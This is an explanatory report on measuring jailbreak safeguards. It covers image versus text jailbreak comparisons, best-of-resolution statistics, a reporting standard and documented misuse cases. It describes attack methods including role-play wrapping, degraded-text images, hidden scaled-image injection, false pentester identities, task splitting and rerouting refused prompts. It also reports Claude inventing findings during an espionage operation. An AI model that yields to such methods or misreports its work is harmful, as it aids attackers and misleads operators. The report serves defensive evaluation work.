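The newest closed models in these comparisons are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both of which have successors. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in a search that included techniques that turned text into images. The search's totals combine text and image attacks, so they don't show which came closer to succeeding.

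A tester comparing text and image attacks on a current product should use the same harmful requests for both and give separate teams equal time to develop each kind of attack. The test can underestimate image attacks if it only converts finished text attacks into pictures, or text attacks if it only uses plain requests. The tester should also report cases where the model misunderstood the attack separately from refusals. If most image attacks fail because the model can't read them, the next model may read them better and be much easier to break.

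## How should the best result over several image resolutions be reported?

A model may answer a picture of a request at one resolution and refuse it at another. Testers of image attacks therefore often try several resolutions and publish the highest success rate, called a best-of-resolution result. Text has no resolution to vary, so comparing this result with a text attack's success rate can make the image attack look much stronger, even if the text attack did better than the image attack at most of the resolutions tried.

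### Why testers try several resolutions

AI products often shrink large images before passing them to the model, as Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) explains. *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes this processing as often undocumented. If a tester tries only one resolution, any text in the image may be too small for the model to read after shrinking, and the attack then fails for a reason unrelated to safeguards. Trying several resolutions reduces this risk.

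Some providers document how they process images. *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, gives the exact resizing rule. A 1920×1080 screenshot reaches some Claude models at 1456×819 and others at its original size. Developers can also set the API to reject an oversized image instead of shrinking it. OpenAI has a "detail" setting that controls image processing, with values that vary by model. A tester using these APIs can therefore control or calculate at least some of the resizing, but an app built on the same model may shrink the image before sending it.

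Resizing by the provider can also leave a test covering fewer resolutions than the report lists. If the provider shrinks every image above a certain size, the two highest resolutions may reach the model at the same size.

### 770 requests at nine resolutions

Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, tested ten vision-language models, six of them closed. They wrapped 770 harmful requests in role-play wording and rendered each one as an image at nine resolutions, with fewer pixels per letter at lower resolutions, which gave 6,930 images. Their main table compares each model's highest image success rate across resolutions with a single text result. The rates are 32.5% for images and 12.7% for text on GPT-4.1, and 42.9% and 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

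On most of the closed models, the success rate rose with resolution and then fell. At the lowest resolution the models could read almost nothing, so almost no attacks worked. In the middle of the range they could read most of the text and often gave harmful answers. At the highest resolution they could read nearly everything, and GPT-4.1 and both Claude models almost always resisted. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed this pattern only loosely, giving harmful answers to 48.1% of the highest-resolution images, about the same rate as for text.

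Song and colleagues checked legibility by asking the models to transcribe the images. At the resolutions where attacks worked best, the closed models got between 78% and 98% of characters right, while a separate text-recognition program got only 67.7%. The images were at least partly readable, but Doubao, a model from ByteDance, got only 69% of words right at its peak, so it may have misread some requests.

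Three AI judges scored every response, and a person decided the 4.1% of cases where they disagreed. The AI judges were told to count a response as unsafe if it showed willingness to help with something harmful, even without useful details. An agreeable answer to a question the model had misread could therefore count as a successful attack. The high agreement between judges doesn't rule this out, since they all had the same instructions.

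Song and colleagues suggest that reading degraded letters leaves a model with less capacity to detect that a request is harmful, which they call "cognitive overload". Another possible explanation is that sharp images are larger, so the model uses more computation on them. To test this, they added blank space to degraded images until they were as large as the sharp ones. Doubao still gave harmful answers to 42.1% of the padded images, compared with 4.7% of the sharp ones.

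They also trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful text from a model's internal signals. For sharp images, it detected the harm in the model's early layers, but for degraded images, only in later ones. This fits the overload hypothesis, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that safety training mostly used clean text, which blurred letters don't resemble closely enough.

The proposed defence tells the model to transcribe the image, judge whether the transcription is harmful, and only then answer. It cut the attack success rate on the open model Qwen3-VL-235B from about 67% to 4% and caused no refusals on 300 harmless documents, but it doubled the length of the output. The instruction also reminds the model to look for harm, which might have helped even without the transcription. The experiments provide much stronger evidence that resolution matters than for any explanation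 of why it does.

### How the reporting rule can reverse the result

On Doubao, whether text or images looked more effective depended on which image result the tester reported. With the same role-play template throughout, text succeeded on 17.3% of requests, high-resolution images on 5.2%, and images at the resolution that worked best on 47.1%. Text would look more than three times as effective as images if the tester used only high-resolution images, while images would look almost three times as effective as text if the tester reported only the best result. Text beat images at seven of the nine resolutions.

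The role-play template also matters. When Song and colleagues removed it, images at the degraded resolution succeeded on only 9.2% of requests to Doubao, and plain text succeeded on none. Resolution made a difference with or without the template, but most of the 47.1% success rate depended on combining the two.

There are three common ways to summarise a test over several settings. The average over settings weights every attempt equally. Reporting the best single setting means giving the highest success rate that any one setting achieved across all requests. Reporting the best setting per request means counting a request as a success if the attack worked at any setting, so the setting can differ from request to request.

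For n requests and S settings, let y be 1 if request i breaks at setting s and 0 if it doesn't. The three summaries are

$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{nS}\sum_{i}\sum_{s}y_{is}$$

$$\text{best single setting}=\max_s\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_{is}$$

$$\text{best setting per request}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\max_s y_{is}$$

Here is an invented test of four requests at three resolutions.

| Request | Low | Medium | High |
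|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the twelve attempts succeeded, so the average is 33%. At medium resolution, the attack succeeded on two of the four requests, so the best single resolution scores 50%. It succeeded on three requests in at least one resolution, so taking the best resolution for each request gives 75%. The average can never exceed the score for the best single resolution, which can never exceed the score for the best resolution per request.

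The same choice came up in earlier research on fooling image classifiers. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, criticised papers that listed several attacks and reported only the highest error rate of any one attack. Suppose there are 100 images and 100 attacks, and each attack fools the classifier on a different image. Every attack has a 1% success rate, but someone who could choose an attack for each image would succeed on all 100. Goodfellow recommended reporting the success rate when the attack is chosen separately for each image.

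Song and colleagues published the success rate at every resolution, so we can calculate the first two summaries for the models they tested. The table covers the six closed models.

| Model | Text | Highest resolution | Average of nine | Best of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 2.1% | 14.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.4% | 42.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 40.8% |
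| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 48.1% | 42.8% | 57.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 17.3% | 4.7% | 13.4% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 35.3% | 44.5% | 47.5% | 70.3% |

Image attacks beat text attacks on all six models if the tester reports the best resolution. If the tester reports the average, images win on three models and text on three, although Claude Haiku 4.5 is practically a tie. At the highest resolution, text is clearly ahead on three models and images on one.

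The average is also flawed because it depends on which resolutions the tester included. Doubao could hardly read the text at three of the nine. Without those three, its average rises from 13.4% to 19.5%, which is higher than the text result. A tester could therefore make an image attack look weaker by adding more illegible images. An average is only meaningful if the mix of resolutions matches how often people would use each one, which isn't the case for an evenly spaced grid.

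The published rates don't show which requests the attack succeeded on at each resolution, so they can't be used to calculate its success rate when the best resolution is chosen for each request. That rate is at least the highest rate at any single resolution and at most the sum of all nine rates. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it is between 40.8% and 70.7%.

### Selection bias

The highest of several measured rates tends to be too high, even if every individual measurement is fair. Each one is partly luck, and picking the highest also picks the luckiest. If S independent settings all have the same true success rate p, and the tester tries n requests at each, the highest observed rate is on average about

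$$p+c_S\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where c is the average highest value of S draws from a standard normal distribution. For nine settings, c is about 1.49. With a true rate of 40% and 770 requests, the highest observed rate is on average 2.6 points too high. With 100 requests, it is about 7 points too high. A tester could then report 47% for the "best" resolution when all nine are equally good.

These figures assume that the nine results are independent. In practice, testers use the same requests at every resolution, and a request that easily gets past the safeguards is likely to do so at several of them. The results therefore tend to be similar, and the highest one exceeds the others by less. If the correlation between results is 0.75, the bias is half as large, or about 1.3 points with 770 requests.

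Something like this seems to have happened in Cisco's test of typographic images. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) reports success rates for 1,000 prompts at twelve type sizes. On GPT-4o, the rates at the ten larger sizes ranged from 5.7% to 7.7% and averaged 6.5%. If all ten sizes were equally effective and the results independent, chance alone would put the highest rate about 1.2 points above the average, which matches the observed 7.7%.

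Another experiment in the same paper included unaltered images at the size where GPT-4o had peaked. This time GPT-4o scored 6.0%. The small Qwen model, which had also peaked at that size, fell from 48.2% to 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3, which had peaked at other sizes, both scored slightly higher than before. Selection bias would produce this pattern, but two models are not much evidence.

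Selection bias is too small to explain Song and colleagues' main results. Doubao's best resolution beat the next best by 12 points, so it is unlikely to have ranked first by chance. On GPT-4.1, three resolutions were within a point of one another, and picking the highest of them might have raised the peak by about a point, but the gap between the model's best resolution and its highest resolution is 30 points.

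### The unequal budget given to text

Using more requests reduces selection bias, but it doesn't make the comparison with text fair. Song and colleagues tried nine versions of each image request and only one of each text request, so the image result would still be the best of nine settings however many requests they used.

How to give text an equal budget depends on the summary. For the best single setting, the tester should try nine different text wordings on all the requests and report the best one. Repeating the same wording nine times isn't equivalent, because all nine runs have the same true success rate. For the best setting per request, repeats do help, since a request that failed once may succeed on a later try. If every request to Doubao had the same 17.3% chance of succeeding on each try, 82% would succeed at least once in nine tries. The true figure would probably be lower because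 some requests are harder than others, but it could still exceed 47.1%.

Repeating the text attack would make little difference on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It failed on all 770 requests, so its true success rate is probably below 0.4%, and nine tries would succeed on at most about 3.5% of requests. A different wording might do much better. In Cisco's test of the same model, text attacks succeeded on 46.6% of prompts, while image attacks reached 21.6% at the best of twelve type sizes. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different prompts and judges and Cisco had turned off the guardrails of the cloud service it used. They still suggest that Song and colleagues' 0% reflects their particular text attack more than text attacks in general.

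Cisco's result is also more convincing because the comparison favored images, which had twelve chances against one for text. Text still beat the best image result on all four models, though by only 0.7 points on the Qwen model, so the extra chances can't explain text's lead.

A tester also needs to know whether a sweep works because the settings differ or just because it allows more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this for an earlier study that had tried 49 settings controlling how a model picks its words. They ran each setting 49 times on two Llama 2 models. The single-try success rate stayed at about 20% for nearly all the settings, but the best-of-49 rate was much higher for the more random settings. Most of the benefit had come from repeated tries with varied answers, and very little from finding a setting with a higher success rate per try.

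The equivalent check for images compares nine tries of the same picture at one resolution with one try at each of nine resolutions. If both succeed on the same share of requests, varying the resolution isn't helping. Song and colleagues' single-try success rates differ so much between resolutions that repeated tries alone probably don't explain their results, but they could explain the results of a sweep where the rates vary less.

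### When the best result is the right one to report

Someone trying to jailbreak a model has no reason to settle for an average resolution. They can draw and upload a request at nine sizes with little extra work or money, and one harmful answer is enough even if the model refuses the other eight times. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends scoring each example against the best attack for it. Otherwise, a paper may conclude that one defence is better against attack X and another is better against attack Y, without showing which defence is stronger.

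A resolution that works on most requests is also easy to share, so once somebody has found one, other people can use it on their first try. They should expect a success rate close to that of the best single setting, as long as the provider hasn't responded to the attack.

Reporting the best setting for each request assumes more about the attacker, who has to see the results of all nine tries and recognise which one worked. That takes some knowledge of the subject. Goodfellow notes that choosing the best attack for each example may also be unrealistic if the provider bans accounts that try too many attacks, the attacker has too little time, or the model responds differently when the attacker uses the winning input again. For a model with random outputs, he suggests choosing the input that does best on average over several tries. The judge's false alarms also add up over the nine tries, as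 in any best-of-k score.

None of these figures is a typical success rate. A company that wants to know how often an ordinary screenshot of a harmful request succeeds against Doubao would be badly misled by 47.1%, and the high-resolution result is much closer. For an attacker who can experiment, the most useful main figure seems to be the result at the best single setting, with the result at an ordinary resolution beside it. Both are needed because the best setting alone exaggerates everyday risk, and the ordinary resolution alone would have hidden a serious weakness in several of these models.

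### Resolution matters differently for different tasks

Song and colleagues' results might suggest that lower resolution generally makes image attacks more effective. Other studies from 2026 don't support this.

| Study | What the attacker wants | Effect of higher resolution or larger type |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | A harmful answer to a request in an image | Success usually rises, then falls |
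| Balakrishnan and colleagues | A harmful answer to a text jailbreak drawn as an image | Success rises, then levels off |
| Liu and colleagues | The model follows a command planted in a document | Success rises |
| Zhao and colleagues | The model reads text that was hidden at full size | Success falls |
| Hua and West | A harmful word escapes an AI moderator | Success usually rises |

*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injection in documents shown to a model as page images. A planted command told the model to replace its answer with a fixed, harmless phrase. On the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, increasing either the page resolution or the type size raised the command's success rate by more than 25 percentage points. The command contained no dangerous content for the model to recognise and refuse, which may be why clearer text only helped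 the attack. At the coarsest setting, the model also answered ordinary questions about the documents less accurately, so some of the apparent safety came from poor reading.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, tested images with hidden text that a model can read only after the image has been shrunk. Across four closed models, the success rate averaged 58.75% at the smallest of four sizes and 17.68%, 6.85% and 5.60% at the larger ones. The attack therefore looks much more successful if only the best size is reported than if the average over sizes, about 22%, is reported. Success here means only that the model reported the hidden text. Web agents shown these images took an action the attacker wanted in about 4% of cases.

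In ASCII art, small characters form a larger picture. Hua and West (2026), in *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art*, drew harmful words this way and had eight models assess the images at ten scales. Detection declined significantly as resolution rose in 37 of 62 combinations of model and drawing style. At high resolution, the models seem to have recognized the small characters but missed the word they formed. But Grok 4.1 Fast's results hardly changed with scale in most styles, and no single cutoff worked for all the models. Hua and West also counted a word as detected only if the model labeled the image's emotion negative, so a model that recognized the word but labeled it neutral would count as a failure.

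Blur gives conflicting results even for harmful requests. Song and colleagues report that it raised the attack success rate on Doubao from 3.5% to 46.9%. In Cisco's test, heavy blur reduced success on all four models, and *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026) also lists it among the conditions that reduced attack success most. The studies used different prompts and mostly different models. Song and colleagues tried eight blur strengths but give only one figure per model, so readers can't tell how much the success rate depends on the strength.

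Results from one study are therefore a poor guide to which resolution will work well in another. A tester who changes the model, the prompts or the goal has to repeat the resolution sweep.

### A reporting standard

A report on an image sweep should let the reader work out what an attacker gained from choosing the resolution. It needs at least the following:

- **A grid fixed in advance.** The tester should choose the resolutions before seeing any results and report all of them. Otherwise, a tester could keep adding resolutions near a promising one, and the reader would never learn how many tries the search took.
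- **The full curve.** The success rate at every resolution shows whether the peak is broad or depends on one lucky setting. If the exact values would help attackers, the public version can label the settings with letters and the tester can give the values to the provider.
- **Separate requests for choosing and scoring.** The tester should pick the best resolution on one set of requests and measure its success rate on another, much as FAR.AI tried promising attacks on new requests. Liu and colleagues did this for planted commands. They ranked 16 candidates on 30 documents, froze the order, and tested it on 60 others.
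- **A result at an ordinary resolution.** The tester should choose this resolution beforehand too, for example the size of a normal screenshot that the model can read easily.
- **Equal tries for text.** If the image attack gets nine settings, the text attack should get nine wordings, chosen in the same way. This can change the result considerably. In Liu and colleagues' test of commands to append a phrase, text led images by 37 points on Qwen3-VL-8B with one candidate and by 3 points with eight. Azulay and colleagues usefully print single-try and best-of-five rates side by side.
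- **Legibility.** The tester should ask the model to transcribe each image in a separate conversation, and report how often it misread the request.
- **The interface and date.** Besides the usual system details for a closed product, the report should give any image settings and say whether the provider resized the images, if the tester knows.

Splitting the requests makes the final estimate less precise. Suppose a tester has 600 requests and uses 200 to choose the resolution and 400 to score it. At a success rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 4.8 points, compared with 3.9 if all 600 were used for scoring. To use every request for scoring, the tester can split them in half, choose a resolution on each half, score it on the other half, and combine the results. If the two halves lead to different choices, that suggests the best resolution isn't clearly better than the rest.

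## What do real attackers do, and how should that shape a test?

In the misuse cases that providers and researchers documented in 2025 and 2026, many attackers got help without an elaborate jailbreak. Some lied about their work or split it into harmless-looking parts. Others asked for things that the safeguards weren't built to block. A test that sends a forbidden request and scores the answer would miss much of this misuse.

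### False identities and divided tasks

The best-described case is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the coding agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also split each attack into small technical jobs for separate copies of the model. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the copies didn't have the wider context. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

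This was a jailbreak in the broad sense, because the operators used false claims to get help that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse. But a judge that scored one answer at a time would probably have rated most of the answers acceptable.

The same kind of lie has worked in a researcher's test. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* describes how the security company LayerX got Claude to attack a network by claiming to be testing the network's defences. LayerX reported the loophole to Anthropic, but it was still open weeks later. Closing it could also block security testers who make the same request honestly.

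The terrorist group Boko Haram seems to have used several methods to get help from chatbots. Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members, who described using six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Both of the group's factions had set up AI units, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that foreign jihadists visited the camps between 2023 and 2025 and taught commanders to write prompts and jailbreak models. Members also disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects, according to Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*. However, one former member quoted by ADF Magazine recalled that he simply asked how to build a bomb and got a detailed answer.

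Juelich's interviews are valuable because they don't depend on what a provider detected. But they rely on people's memories, and some of the accounts go back to 2023, when many models had weaker safeguards. One fighter said that "AI gives you accuracy", according to Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), which is evidence that he trusted the answers but doesn't show that they were right.

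### Requests that met no refusal

A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the studio's instructions looked like ordinary role-play and that no single conversation revealed the fraud. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the conversations Anthropic sampled. The studio had no refusals to overcome, so a jailbreak success rate would have been irrelevant.

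Two research programmes that used Claude to study and redesign toxins also went largely unblocked. Anthropic had built its biology classifier to keep novices from making known weapons of mass harm, but this work involved new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region. A benchmark of clearly forbidden requests leaves out cases like these, where even someone who read every message might not know what the researchers intended.

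Lawsuits and police investigations could eventually provide a more independent record. Timm and colleagues cite a 2026 Florida lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of letting ChatGPT help mass shooters, and press coverage of a soldier who used AI to plan a Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas. A lawsuit contains one side's accusations, so it is weak evidence until a court has examined them. The most useful detail for a tester would be whether the model answered plain questions or the user had to trick it.

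### Stolen accounts and weaker models

Attackers refused by one model can often use another. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make a virus more dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* reports that the request came through a reseller serving dozens of life scientists. When Claude refused a prompt, the reseller's software automatically sent it to a competitor's model with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days under new identities. Within weeks, Claude was helping to edit write-ups of the same research.

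Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages about bird flu with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models. Anthropic describes the help as mostly clerical and much more limited than what a stronger model could have given. If this is right, the safeguards reduced the harm even though the researcher kept getting answers.

Open-weight models are another alternative, and free tools can now easily remove much of their refusal training. An attacker might use such a model for most of a project and try to jailbreak a commercial one only for the hardest parts.

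Some attackers use other people's accounts. In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political organisations, using Claude only through stolen API keys (the codes that identify a paying customer). When a provider blocks a stolen key, the legitimate customer loses access too, and the attacker can switch to another key.

Some attackers also appear to search systematically for jailbreaks. Anthropic describes an AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's hidden reasoning to train its own model. The lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques on a larger scale. Few ordinary criminals would run a search like this, but the case shows that real attackers can have large search budgets.

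### How reporting affects the record

Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and it can report only the misuse it notices. It also chooses which cases to publish, and it warns that the cases in its 2026 report aren't typical.

Known cases can badly misrepresent the mix of attackers, because some kinds of attack are easier to detect than others. Suppose 900 attackers each ask a few questions and 100 run long automated operations. If the provider detects 1% of the first group and half of the second, it will find 9 people asking questions and 50 running operations. The long operations would make up about 85% of known cases but only 10% of all cases.

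Anthropic reviewed a larger set of cases, 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The set is still limited to accounts that Anthropic caught through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and that had enough detail to study. The share of medium- and high-risk attackers rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026). This may be because attackers became more dangerous, because Anthropic got better at finding the dangerous ones, or both.

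Researchers from Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde studied 97,895 discussion threads from criminal forums and found that most jailbreaks soon stopped working, according to Particle.news' *Major Study Finds Generative AI Has Yet to Transform Cybercrime*. Most AI use was in simple, high-volume schemes such as spam and romance scams. The threads underrepresent skilled groups, which have good reason to keep their methods private, but probably reflect ordinary criminals better than Anthropic's selected cases do.

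A lack of known cases is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber use of its Fable or Mythos models through August 2026. But Fable 5 had been generally available for only about two months by then, so this is weak evidence that its safeguards can stop determined attackers.

### What tests often leave out

Current safeguard evaluations mostly test the model and leave out other parts of the product, such as access controls and monitoring, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI. Real cases suggest that leaving these out can make attackers look stronger or weaker than they really are.

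**Bans and detection.** A test that allows thousands of free tries can overstate what someone with an ordinary account could achieve. If each try succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability b, the expected number of bans before the first success is

$$b\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With p at 1% and b at 5%, the attacker can expect about five bans. If replacing an account takes two days, the search takes ten days longer, even if the tries themselves take an hour. An attacker with many stolen keys may lose only seconds to each ban. Like the best-of-k formula, this one assumes that tries are independent.

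Detection may also come too late. In the 2025 spying case, Anthropic spent ten days investigating and banning accounts, and the group had already broken into some of its targets. A test should therefore record how much the attacker achieved before the ban.

Timm and colleagues warn that if one model refuses to help terrorists, they could "shop around" for another that will. A tester can account for this by letting the red team use other models, including open-weight ones, and measuring how much more the team can do with the tested product.

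**Long tasks and agents.** The 2025 spying group used software that tracked an attack over several days and passed results from one job to the next. Testers can imitate this on an isolated network and judge whether the agent completes the intrusion, instead of scoring each message. The provider's monitoring should run during the test.

During the spying operation, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check the results, which a novice may be unable to do.

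A test can represent such an attacker by withholding the correct answer from red-teamers and penalising wrong submissions. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) calls this the most realistic of three options. The other two are allowing repeated submissions without a penalty and telling red-teamers the answer in advance. Both make the attack easier, so a test that uses them is less likely to underestimate the risk.

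### The AI Security Institute's principles

A provider needs to know which attackers its safeguards are meant to stop before it can choose among these options. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a five-step process:

1. The provider states what the safeguards must prevent and writes down its threat model.
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use. These include measures that block harmful answers, control who gets access, and keep the other safeguards effective over time.
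3. It gathers evidence, for example from red-teaming, fixed prompt sets and automated attacks. Outsiders should produce some of this evidence or review it.
4. It plans regular retests, since people will find new jailbreaks after launch.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and explains why.

Writing down the type of attacker before testing makes it harder for a company to advertise a good result against casual users as protection against experts. But these steps don't establish how many hours of resistance are enough.

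### From red-team effort to risk

Clymer and colleagues try to answer that question with a safety case for an imaginary AI assistant. They estimate how much the assistant increases the risk that novices will cause one kind of large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks of work. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents their method as one possible approach.

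Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers from the protected assistant. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards.

The developer tests bans separately. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts but learn when they would have lost one, and the developer adds time to their scores. Another red team measures how long it takes to get a new account. This way, bans affect the scores without interrupting the main test.

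The developer next estimates risk with

$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here a is the expected number of attempts (per year, for example), D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f_T(t) is the distribution of how long people are willing to spend. The risk that the assistant adds is the risk calculated for the protected assistant minus the risk calculated for a world without the assistant. The published formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, which looks like a misprint.

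Safeguards enter the model as a delay. If a novice makes Q requests per day, and needs time E(r) to get past the safeguards for r requests, then

$$p_{\text{protected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

The novice reaches the same chance of success as without safeguards, but takes E(r) longer.

Suppose there are ten attempts a year, and anyone who finishes the work has a 20% chance of success. The work takes 30 days with an unprotected assistant. Red-teamers need another 20 days to get past the safeguards and would lose five accounts, with a two-day delay for each, so the safeguards add 30 days. These numbers are invented, as are the shares of novices who persist.

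| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 3% | 0.06 |
| Unprotected assistant | 30 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Protected assistant | 60 | 15% | 0.30 |

The protected assistant adds 0.24 successes per year, compared with 0.94 for the unprotected one. The developer would multiply each figure by the expected damage and compare the result with a limit set beforehand.

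Red-teaming continues after launch, and red-teamers may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them, as a novice could. If the estimated risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, the risk passed the limit three months after someone released a universal jailbreak. This gives the developer enough time to respond, but only with the simulation's example settings.

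### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They accept that some of its assumptions are false, but think a developer can choose values that avoid understating the risk.

The estimate of how long people will persist is especially uncertain because few people attempt such attacks and researchers can't easily survey them. If 30% of the novices in the example, rather than 15%, would spend 60 days, the risk added by the protected assistant would rise from 0.24 to 0.54 successes per year, even though the red-team results would be the same.

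The model also assumes that novices make the same requests, in the same order, with or without safeguards. Real attackers may rewrite the task or use another AI model for part of it. Someone who needs the protected assistant for only 30 of 300 requests may spend much less time on jailbreaks than the red team did. The developer would then overestimate the delay.

A reseller or an online group can give the same method to many people at once, so another assumption, that each attempt is independent, can fail. DW reports that researchers found extremists on Telegram sharing prompts, strategies for getting answers from chatbots, and the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Continuous testing could detect a method that spreads publicly, but might miss one that a small group keeps to itself.

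The time that bans add to an attack is also hard to measure. Red-teamers can't legally steal accounts, so experts have to estimate how much theft would help. Recent cases suggest that theft could be the quickest way around a ban, so a legal test is a poor guide to how long bans delay real attackers.

The one-month response time also limits which harms the method can cover. In one case from Anthropic's 2026 report, attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Clymer and colleagues say their method works better for harms that take weeks of interaction, and they leave faster ones as an open problem. The method also covers only novices, so a provider would need a separate argument about state-backed groups and trained scientists.

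Despite these problems, the calculation is useful because it shows which uncertainties matter. Someone who disagrees with the conclusion can change the ban cost or the number of attempts and see how much the risk changes.

### Are today's attackers a good guide?

Tests based on past misuse could miss methods that attackers have since adopted. In November 2025, Anthropic described largely automated hacking by one state-linked group. By September 2026, it was reporting similar methods among every class of cyber attacker it had investigated, including individuals working alone. A provider that had assumed amateurs would only type questions into a chatbot would have been wrong within a year. Public software now provides much of what the state-linked group had to build.

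A test should cover known attacks at a minimum. Attackers already use stolen keys and divided tasks, which is a good reason to include them, but testers shouldn't leave out an attack just because no one has reported it. Testers can allow for future attackers by using red-teamers with more skill and time than known attackers have, and by repeating the tests as models and tools improve.

This reply is less convincing for rare but catastrophic harms, because it would be unacceptable to wait for a documented case. For biological weapons, a tester has to rely more on expert judgement about what an attacker could do. But experts can overlook simple methods, and the reseller that automatically switched models shows why even these tests should use evidence from real cases.

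### Three attackers to test

The table suggests starting points for three different attackers. The budgets are judgements, and a tester should replace them with specific limits before starting.

| | Casual user | Persistent amateur | Funded expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | One ordinary account, usually in an app | Several accounts, an API and open-weight models | Many accounts, possibly stolen or resold, plus agents and custom software |
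| **Budget** | A few tries over several minutes | Weeks of work and up to $30,000 | Months of work by a skilled team |
| **Feedback** | The answer or refusal shown on screen | Refusals, bans and advice from online groups, but limited ability to check answers | Automated scoring and experts who can test the results |
| **Modalities** | Typed text and ordinary photos or screenshots | Text and images, mostly with published techniques | Any mix of text, images, files and tools, adapted to the target |
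| **Fitting measure** | Success rate after one try and after five, with normal settings | Time and money needed for a set of correct, useful answers, including the cost of bans | Expert hours needed to find a reusable jailbreak, and how much of a full task the group completes before detection |
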